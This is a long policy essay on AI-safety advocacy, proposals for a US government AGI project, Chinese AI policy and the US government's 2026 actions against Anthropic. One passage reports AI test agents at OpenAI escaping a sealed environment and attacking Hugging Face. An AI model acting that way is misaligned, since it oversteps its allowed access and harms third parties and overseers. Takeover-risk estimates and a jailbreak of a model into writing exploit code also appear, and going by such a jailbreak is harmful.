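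Alex McCoy, who led the left wing of Humans First until it broke away, considers this a kind of anti-politics. He told Transformer that Congress will act on AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. In his view, safety advocates can match the industry's money only by allying with people worried about jobs, surveillance and their children. He argues that these problems all stem from companies that answer to nobody. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group, which suggests why he wants allies.

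Some of Leicht's predictions have come true. Humans First shifted its focus towards data centres, and its critics called it an astroturfing operation. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with its new director of public engagement within about two weeks, after clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the wording. Still, most of the criticism of Humans First came from people who already opposed AI regulation, on X and in private conversations in Washington, so it is weak evidence that the group put the public off.

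Expert advocacy can also lose sight of extinction, though Leicht gives this less weight. In 2026 the French AI safety think tank CeSIA searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. About 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% mentioned extinction or similar outcomes. Around ten civil-society groups, most of which had signed a public call for limits on dangerous AI, submitted a joint document that named no specific risk, because they feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA declined to sign, but admitted that it had once removed the page about risks from its own website to look more respectable.

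Yudkowsky and Soares object to both kinds of softening. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* they argue that people notice when a campaigner's stated concern is not the real one, and that the tactic has already backfired several times. Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) that advocates worry about respectability because they assume politicians have heard the argument and need persuading, when most have never heard it. ControlAI has tested this by briefing legislators, most extensively in Britain.

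### A warning nobody can take back

The last reason for caution applies even to someone who is fairly sure that outreach would help. Suppose that briefing a minister about AGI would do harm, and that ten researchers each decide independently whether to do it. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it a good idea, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). With twenty researchers, it is about 88%.

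*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) showed that well-meaning people who each act on their own judgement will take such steps more often than is best. It proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people give weight to what the group would choose. If the ten researchers voted and followed the majority, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 0.015%. Szilárd's attempt at secrecy in 1939 failed in the same way, because a single group did not go along with it.

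These figures hold only if people make mistakes independently. Alignment researchers read the same essays and argue with the same colleagues, so many of them may be wrong together. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a harmful briefing would be only 10%, but a vote would not reduce it. Letting any one person veto outreach would instead make it too easy to block useful briefings. If the briefing would help, and each researcher has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 65% chance that somebody blocks it.

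*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that the historical record doesn't clearly favour conformity. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse shrinks when people treat the restraint of others as evidence. Someone who notices that nine informed colleagues have kept quiet should wonder what they know. But in a field where speaking is taboo, the nine may be quiet because everyone else is, and then their silence is little evidence of whether speaking is a good idea.

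A single briefing may also matter less than the argument implies. The head of CeSIA cites research in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective persuasion methods tested, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that one half-hour meeting with a minister's aide achieves almost nothing. Even the Einstein letter achieved little at first. If officials need many conversations before they act, one reckless researcher is less dangerous than the 65% figure implies, though a persuasive one is also less useful.

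### What changed after ChatGPT

Secrecy had little left to protect after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forum writer who had opposed talking to governments now thought it one of the best options available, because the AGI race had started without government involvement. The writer wanted officials to have draft treaties ready in case an alarming incident made agreement possible.

Others had moved earlier, including Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. He cut back his technical work in 2022 because he expected a surge of interest. At a rich acquaintance's party, he had noticed that well-connected guests were growing anxious about AI. He finished a paper for a general audience months early and held it back until GPT-4 came out.

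The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute is now called, made the most striking change. After two decades spent mainly on the theory of how to make advanced AI safe, it decided in 2023 to put policy and communications ahead of research, and announced this early the next year. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier development for a very long time. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, set the goal of convincing the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. MIRI also began some work in Washington, within the limits that US law places on lobbying by charities.

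MIRI changed its approach because, by its own account, research had come to look less promising and a treaty more so. Outreach also carried less risk by then, because the race it might have started was already under way. MIRI did not conclude that the old fear had been wrong. Someone could have agreed with the case for silence in 2013 and the case for speaking in 2023 without changing their view of how politicians behave.

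Yudkowsky and Soares, MIRI's president, took their argument to the general public in September 2025 with a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Sanders was among the first politicians to engage with their argument, which Transformer linked to his career of opposing unaccountable billionaires. That motive is closer to the control argument than to a fear of misaligned machines. The next month Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco against the AI race, which drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

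### Research or political will

Some advocates think the field still puts far too little effort into persuasion. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for strict safety laws. In 2025 he used public websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. He sorted them by job title and divided managers' time according to what their staff did. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The count covers work on laws and institutions and excludes technical alignment research.

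Green-Lowe had an interest in the result. Most of the field's large donors had refused to fund his group, and he was asking the public for money. He did not publish his list of names, so nobody can easily check it. He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, which worked against him because including them would have raised the ratio to about 4. But he also left out the ten people at his own organisation, and counting all ten as advocates would have lowered it to about 3.1.

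He argues that policy research helps only through the people who use it, so it is worth doing only if there are enough of them. This assumes that the field already knows which policies to promote. Muehlhauser's uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm favors research instead, because if nobody knows whether a law would help, more advocates would only make it more likely to pass.

In mid-2026 the head of CeSIA argued that political will had become the bottleneck. He cited Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, who says about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would remove much of the risk if companies were willing to adopt them. A reader recalled that Shlegeris had meant AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt had estimated that the risk of an AI takeover would fall from about 45% with efforts like today's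 to about 7% under a strong international agreement that slowed development. He later raised the second figure to 19%. These estimates are one expert's judgement, and the size of the revision shows how uncertain they are. Even the revised figures imply that an agreement would cut the risk by more than half.

The head of CeSIA, a think tank that does this kind of work, warned readers that he benefits if donors agree with him. He also conceded that Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, and the company's White House meeting about it may have done more to make politicians aware of cyber risks than all the civil-society groups combined. But the ministers' advisers he met were interested only in hacking, and some asked whether the model was just hype. He argues that officials seldom draw the wider lesson on their own, so they need to be prepared before the next incident.

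### The case for working quietly

Researchers can inform politicians privately without starting a public campaign. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, two foundations paid for research on what might happen to its nuclear weapons. The president of one foundation arranged a private meeting where the researchers presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a law, which the researchers helped to draft, to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser uses the case to show how much a few well-informed people can achieve without a popular movement, though he doesn't claim that AI poses the same kind of problem. The circumstances also helped, because Nunn and Lugar were already working on a similar plan and dismantling a rival's missiles threatened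 no powerful American industry.

Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, made the same case for AI in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He credits most concrete progress to dozens of people who worked behind the scenes for years. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for AI companies, the companies' own scaling policies and US controls on chip exports. He doubts that public argument can achieve much more while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused few deaths. Yet he also thinks a lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and he wants people who believe superintelligence will kill everyone to say so loudly and repeatedly.

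Outsiders find quiet work hard to judge. The participant who had joined an AI company to advise decision-makers thought the plan had gone well, but admitted that the public would see little evidence of that. Measures few voters know about are also easy to abandon. Anthropic's promise to pause on its own, part of one of the scaling policies on Muehlhauser's list, lasted less than three years.

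## Proposals for a government AGI project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence, published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. Researchers who avoided politicians had feared that outreach would lead to such a project. Aschenbrenner thought it was inevitable and better than the alternatives.

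He expected a soft nationalization, in which the leading developers would more or less voluntarily merge into a joint venture with cloud providers and the government, rather than an outright seizure of AI companies. The government might deal with them as the Pentagon deals with Boeing. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. His precedent was March 2020, when the United States went from neglecting covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress approved spending worth more than 10% of GDP. He expected AI to cause similar alarm, for example by helping a novice make a biological weapon.

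Aschenbrenner mainly predicted a government AGI project, though he also called it the only sane option. He argued that if the project was inevitable, the government should start early, because it would need a couple of years to secure the labs and prepare officials. That advice is much weaker if the project is avoidable, because his essay could then persuade officials to begin a project they would otherwise never have started.

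### From an essay to Congress

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress on China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first item in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). The panel wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation included no budget figure or safety conditions. It defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence.

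The timing, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, suggests influence but doesn't establish it. Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission, told Axios (2025) that he had put the idea to his colleagues, warning them that China could surprise the United States at any time and that they shouldn't rely on the intelligence services to notice. He doesn't mention Aschenbrenner in the published interview, but it was edited. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also predates the essay. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" to Musk in 2015, and Politico published Samuel Hammond's article *We need a Manhattan project for AI safety* in May 2023.

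The essay's influence is easier to document among people who write about AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a national project might work, links to the essay and the commission's report. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, bases its scenario of a US national project on stories by Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei. Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, also recommended the essay on social media in September 2024. None of this shows that the essay changed a government decision.

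Kuiken's interview is better evidence about how officials respond to warnings. When Axios asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had AGI than the Chinese government. He held Karnofsky's competition frame although he, like OpenAI's founders, had heard about the danger.

Congress did not create the project. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the essay's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of those about technology were holding up, but most of the political ones were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had not used its emergency production powers to set up such a project. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so he could still be right. The US-China Commission's priorities had also changed. In 2025 its first request was for a single agency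 to run export controls and sanctions, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The article mentions no AGI project, but one recommendation touching on AI is classified.

### What the Genesis Mission pays for

The executive branch took up the Manhattan Project comparison. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to the defence website War on the Rocks. That November President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Wright's department runs national laboratories that grew out of the original project, so it had its own reason to make the comparison.

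The Genesis Mission's stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). The Energy Department is building a shared platform that gives researchers federal data, computing power and AI tools. It plans to train models on the data and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research, Tech Policy Press reported. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* lists examples that range from finding the causes of chronic disease to designing parts for nuclear weapons. None of these examples is about building AGI or about alignment.

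The Department of Energy's language can suggest otherwise. In October 2026 it announced awards for "Super Intelligence (SI) for science", which brought the first year's total to 297 projects (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The department is using "super intelligence" in the government's broad sense.

The order set no defined budget, as Scientific American noted. The news site FedScoop reported the main sums in *Energy needs 'a lot more' funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* and *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*:

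| Money | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First investments, December 2025 | $320 million | Announced |
| Grants for research teams, 2026 | $293 million | Opened to applicants |
| Contributions from about 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | Committed |
| Contributions from industry, including computing power and access to models | $2.5 billion | Committed |
| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, 2027 | $1.2 billion | Rejected by both chambers of Congress |
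| Senate draft for Genesis-related work, 2027 | Up to about $468 million | Not yet law |

Some of these sums may overlap, so they can't be added together. But even $5 billion in a single year would be small next to the original Manhattan Project, which in its most expensive year took a share of GDP that would be worth more than $100 billion today.

Some of the money may not be new either. Zhang (2026) writes in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that the mission's director, Darío Gil, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to it. Other science faces cuts. Liu (2026) reports in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* that the White House proposed reducing the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Karnofsky had named that foundation as a suitable funder of alignment research.

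The mission has probably done little to bring AGI closer. AI companies are giving it computing power and models, so it is using their technology more than funding their next advance. It could still help them indirectly, because one project aims to improve semiconductor design, and agents that automate physics research might also be useful in AI. So far, though, it looks more like what happened with nanotechnology than with the atomic bomb, because officials adopted the dramatic comparison and spent the money on science they already wanted.

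### The case for a single project

The Genesis Mission therefore provides little evidence about whether a real AGI project would be wise. Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for one is that it could pause more easily than competing companies could. He expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over AI research and improves itself extremely fast. Developers might then need to stop for three months because their alignment tests had become ambiguous. A single project with a clear lead over foreign rivals could use some of that lead to stop, without persuading any domestic competitor to do the same.

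This has some support from Gan's model, in which a common pace reduced the risk far more than one lab slowing down alone. A merged project could set such a pace for everyone inside it. The government could also leave the companies separate and impose a common pace by law, but Aschenbrenner feared that regulation would be too slow for a crisis that changed every week.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that a lead helps only if the people in charge want to use it for safety, and finds little sign that the Trump administration does. Announcing a three-month stop would also be politically difficult for a project that Congress funded to beat China. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany had given up its rival project.

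The second argument for a government project is security. If spies can copy a finished model, the thief decides how carefully to use it, whatever precautions the original developer took. Aschenbrenner thought private companies could probably never keep out a determined Chinese intelligence service. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND research that likewise found that preventing such theft may be impossible without government help.

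But a government project would still have to buy equipment that already exists. *America's Superintelligence Project* warns that Chinese parts could carry hidden means of spying or sabotage into the most sensitive data centres, and that moving production to the United States would take years. The government could also help guard private labs without merging them, so the need for better security supports state involvement more than it supports a single project.

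Barnett and Scher rated the risks of a national project against three alternatives:

| Scenario | Losing control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

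According to these ratings, a national project would make it harder for terrorists and criminals to obtain dangerous AI, but it would increase the risks of war and tyranny and leave the risk of losing control high. The ratings are judgements by two researchers whose institute campaigns for a halt, which they concede would be difficult to achieve. Someone who considers alignment much easier than they do would rate the risk of losing control lower under both private and state development, but would still have to weigh misuse against war and tyranny.

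### Why a rival might not wait

A national AGI project would be difficult to hide, and other countries could easily see it as a threat. In October 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark argued in *The Hopium Wars* that if Western countries tried to dominate AGI, China would almost certainly do the same, and both would cut corners on safety. He called this a "suicide race" because he expected developers to build AGI before they could control it, in which case both countries would lose, whoever finished first. He wanted each country to adopt safety standards in its own interest and to allow only AI that people know how to control.

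*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, identifies a problem that would remain even if alignment were easy. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that advantage is the best reason both for the United States to build it quickly and for China to attack before the Americans finish. Defenders of a crash programme therefore need to explain why China would not attack.

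A rival state might not attack a government AGI project if it did not believe in superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that a state would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. Neither is a dependable protection, and a government that publicly launched a Manhattan Project for AGI would weaken both.

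In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who now runs AI at Meta, proposed that states keep the peace by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead, for example with cyberattacks. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction". The threat would deter states from seeking dominance, and each government would go more slowly because it expected interference.

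Barnett and Scher point out that for deterrence by sabotage to work, projects must be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage them. A government project as well guarded as Aschenbrenner wanted would upset that balance. If Chinese officials could no longer see what the Americans were doing, or expected to lose the ability to stop it, they would have a reason to strike early. The security argument for a single project therefore conflicts with the main proposal for keeping the peace between rival projects.

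### Alignment research in secret

Aschenbrenner's project would also change who could work on alignment. He envisaged extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed rooms and less freedom to leave. Some alignment researchers would have closer access to the most capable models than before. Everyone else, including academics, foreign researchers and outside evaluators, might lose access altogether.

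Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, objected to secrecy in his April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He feared that a small, isolated group would have to make the hardest safety decisions without enough outside criticism, and that secrecy would help a few people seize power. The objection applies to companies as well as governments, since companies can also keep their best models for internal use. Governments can add security clearances and criminal penalties, which make their secrecy harder to break.

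In *Early US policy priorities for AGI* (2025), Kokotajlo's group complains that only a handful of people in the US government understood what AI companies were trying to build, and argues that without a strong government response, company leaders would keep control of the future. Someone can consistently want officials to understand AGI and oppose a secret project to build it, but that understanding may lead officials to start one.

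Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a centralised AGI project less dangerous, without taking a side on whether to centralise. Drawing on interviews with experts, she proposes that Congress give a board of technical specialists the legal power to stop the training of a new model. Either technical staff or leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would need positive evidence that continuing was safe before each new stage. Its leaders would also have to be willing to give up on building AGI quickly if alignment looked too hard.

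To keep those leaders promptly informed, staff would report at fixed intervals, after a set increase in the computing power behind a model, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US intelligence system that sends urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, that system cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. She also wants a channel for dissent that would require the project to resolve complaints, with a representative to protect each complainant's identity. Szilárd's petition, which never reached Truman, shows why such a channel would matter.

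These measures would make an internal warning more likely to get through. They would do less to catch a mistake that everyone inside the project shared, because nobody outside could check the work. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends separate teams for different approaches to alignment, since nobody knows which will succeed, but those teams would still depend on the same leaders for money and computing power. Congress would also have to pass the protections into law before the project began, and the commission's recommendation contains none of them.

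### Presidents and chief executives

Aschenbrenner argued that democratic governments already control weapons that could destroy society, and that courts, laws and soldiers who refuse illegal orders limit how governments use them. He thought it far more radical to give such power to chief executives. He wrote that special arrangements for governing AI companies had "collapsed the first time they were tested", and the failure of OpenAI's board to remove Altman supports this. He also wanted Congress to know about the project and suggested that the Senate confirm its senior officials, because he did not want to repeat the wartime secrecy around the atomic bomb.

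A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks accepts that a president is in some ways more accountable than an AI executive. Congress can impeach a president and the military can refuse an unlawful order, whereas AI executives answer mainly to investors. But the article notes that a US president can order a nuclear strike alone, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with that. Moving control of superintelligence from a company executive to a president would not by itself prevent one person from having too much power.

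The checks that Aschenbrenner trusted also depend on people. Soldiers can stop an illegal order if enough of them refuse to carry it out, but a government with obedient superintelligent machines would need far fewer soldiers. Katzke and Futerman therefore warn that an American monopoly could help a dictator emerge in the United States. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought expected a merger to reduce racing among Western companies but thought it might intensify the race with China. They tentatively opposed it, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies can expose one another's abuses, and a government without its own AGI project can regulate them all. But keeping companies private does not guarantee that power stays divided, because the US government can coerce a developer without owning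 it, as it did with Anthropic in 2026.

War on the Rocks finds the nuclear comparison more flawed on safety. Nuclear states guard their weapons and design them so that nobody can use them without permission, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. A government project could avoid that problem by keeping its best models to itself, but it would face another problem that nuclear guards do not.

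Military guards and vetted staff would protect an AGI project against thieves, but they would not necessarily contain the AI, which, unlike a warhead, might try to escape. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a sealed computer environment, on a task its designers thought impossible. The agents built an unauthorised message board, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked out that they needed to leave the environment. They found a weakness that let them onto the internet, then attacked the AI company Hugging Face to get the information they wanted.

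### Is China racing?

The case for urgency depends heavily on competition with China. When the commission published its report in 2024, one of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). For *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found only a handful of references to AGI, all in the sections that recommended an American project. He argued that the commission had not shown that China was racing to build AGI, though he did not rule it out.

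China wants to lead in AI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make it the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion in Lovely's conversion. He compared this with a forecast of $827 billion for the global AI market in 2030. China's target is less than a quarter of that, which looks more like industrial policy than a plan to dominate the world with superintelligence. The plan also called for AI laws and ethical rules. However, it is nine years old and predates ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders want now.

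*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, still found no clear public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. It also noted that the US government had loosened its controls on chip exports, which would be odd if the government believed it was in such a race. The commission's own report of November 2026, as summarised in UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, describes serious obstacles for China. Chinese companies lag in making advanced chips, and the gap in computing power remains large. The Chinese army nevertheless wants Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese companies have used some remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. This is good evidence of military interest in AI, but an army can want better chips for many purposes besides AGI.

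Recent Chinese statements put more weight on safety. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering an AI system's whole life cycle, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

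The essay can support either side of the American debate. It suggests that some people close to the Chinese leadership understand the danger and might agree to limits, but also that they take superintelligence seriously. According to the acceleration argument, people who take it seriously may decide to build it. Safety standards would not settle the matter, since a government can regulate chatbots strictly and still fund a secret military programme. China's spending, recruitment and use of computing power would be better evidence than anything it publishes.

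Karnofsky had put that kind of intelligence at the top of his list for governments. Kuiken wanted the United States to assume that China might be further ahead than it looked. His caution has some basis, because the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb much sooner than American officials expected. But a government that always assumes the worst will race whether or not it has a rival, and an American project may give China a reason to race, which it has so far lacked.

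## The US government's use of power over Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice used existing laws to coerce Anthropic, a private developer, though it has not started an AGI project of its own. In February and March the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, blacklisted the company for refusing to drop two limits on military use of its models. In June the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two most capable models for 18 days. Both episodes left official documents and court papers, so readers can compare the control argument with what a government did.

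### Two limits on military use

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since November 2024. From March 2025 they had a special version, whose usage policy banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department seems to have raised no objection at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

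That autumn the department began to insist on "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up its other restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that a model searching through data on Americans might break privacy laws by retrieving far more than anyone intended. Amodei also feared deliberate abuse, and in January 2026 he published an essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI. The department held that no company should dictate how the military operates.

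On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. No American company had ever received that label. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. It was odd to make both threats, since together they implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Using the Act would have been a form of soft nationalization.

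Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position and that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a boycott. The formal letters that reached the company on 4 March were much narrower. Amodei (2026) explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that they covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. The government's lawyers later accepted in court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work.

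### Two statutes, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Under the older one, a supply-chain risk has to come from "an adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader and covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, suspended the designation under the older law, along with Trump's and Hegseth's bans. She stressed that the Pentagon was free to stop buying Claude. But the Pentagon's own records listed Anthropic's "hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the designation, and she concluded that the government was probably punishing the company for its speech. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants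 Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). On 27 August the California court set aside the designation it had suspended in March.

Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" its product by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. The judges found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute rather than Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety, since it had kept buying from the company through years of that advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive because it appears in a list that begins with sabotage. She warned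 that the government could now blacklist any contractor for enforcing a restriction it disliked.

The majority had a point about the risk, since an army can't easily check what a supplier has trained into a model, and a company that can make Claude refuse surveillance could also make it refuse a lawful order during a war. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified military systems a day later.

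Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. The ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

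### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The second episode began in April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected partners, for defensive use. Trump responded on 2 June by signing an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government would help select. Under one clause, the scheme could not be read as a mandatory licence.

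A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for everyone, and Mythos 5, which had fewer and was for trusted partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either version, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

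The administration said it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep those skills from attackers, although officials may have worried about what a better jailbreak would make possible.

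The legal basis was weak. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It had often sent such letters about chips for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this one's breadth unprecedented. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, yet it covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but doesn't receive the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its source code. Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could answer that a foreign lab can train a copy of a model on enough of its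 replies, but the rules don't normally count the possibility of extraction as an export.

Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in court on 23 June. On 26 June Commerce let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes such conditions as the terms for getting back online.

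Some observers saw the withdrawal as revenge for the Pentagon dispute. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model had seriously frightened officials and suspected that they wanted to hurt a company they disliked. But OpenAI, which was on good terms with the administration, faced a similar restriction. On 26 June it limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got permission for a broad launch about two weeks later. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) took this as evidence of a policy for the whole industry. Hostility may still explain why Anthropic got an order while OpenAI got a request, but Amodei had first resisted a request to pull Fable 5 voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government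 standoff* (Bove, 2026).

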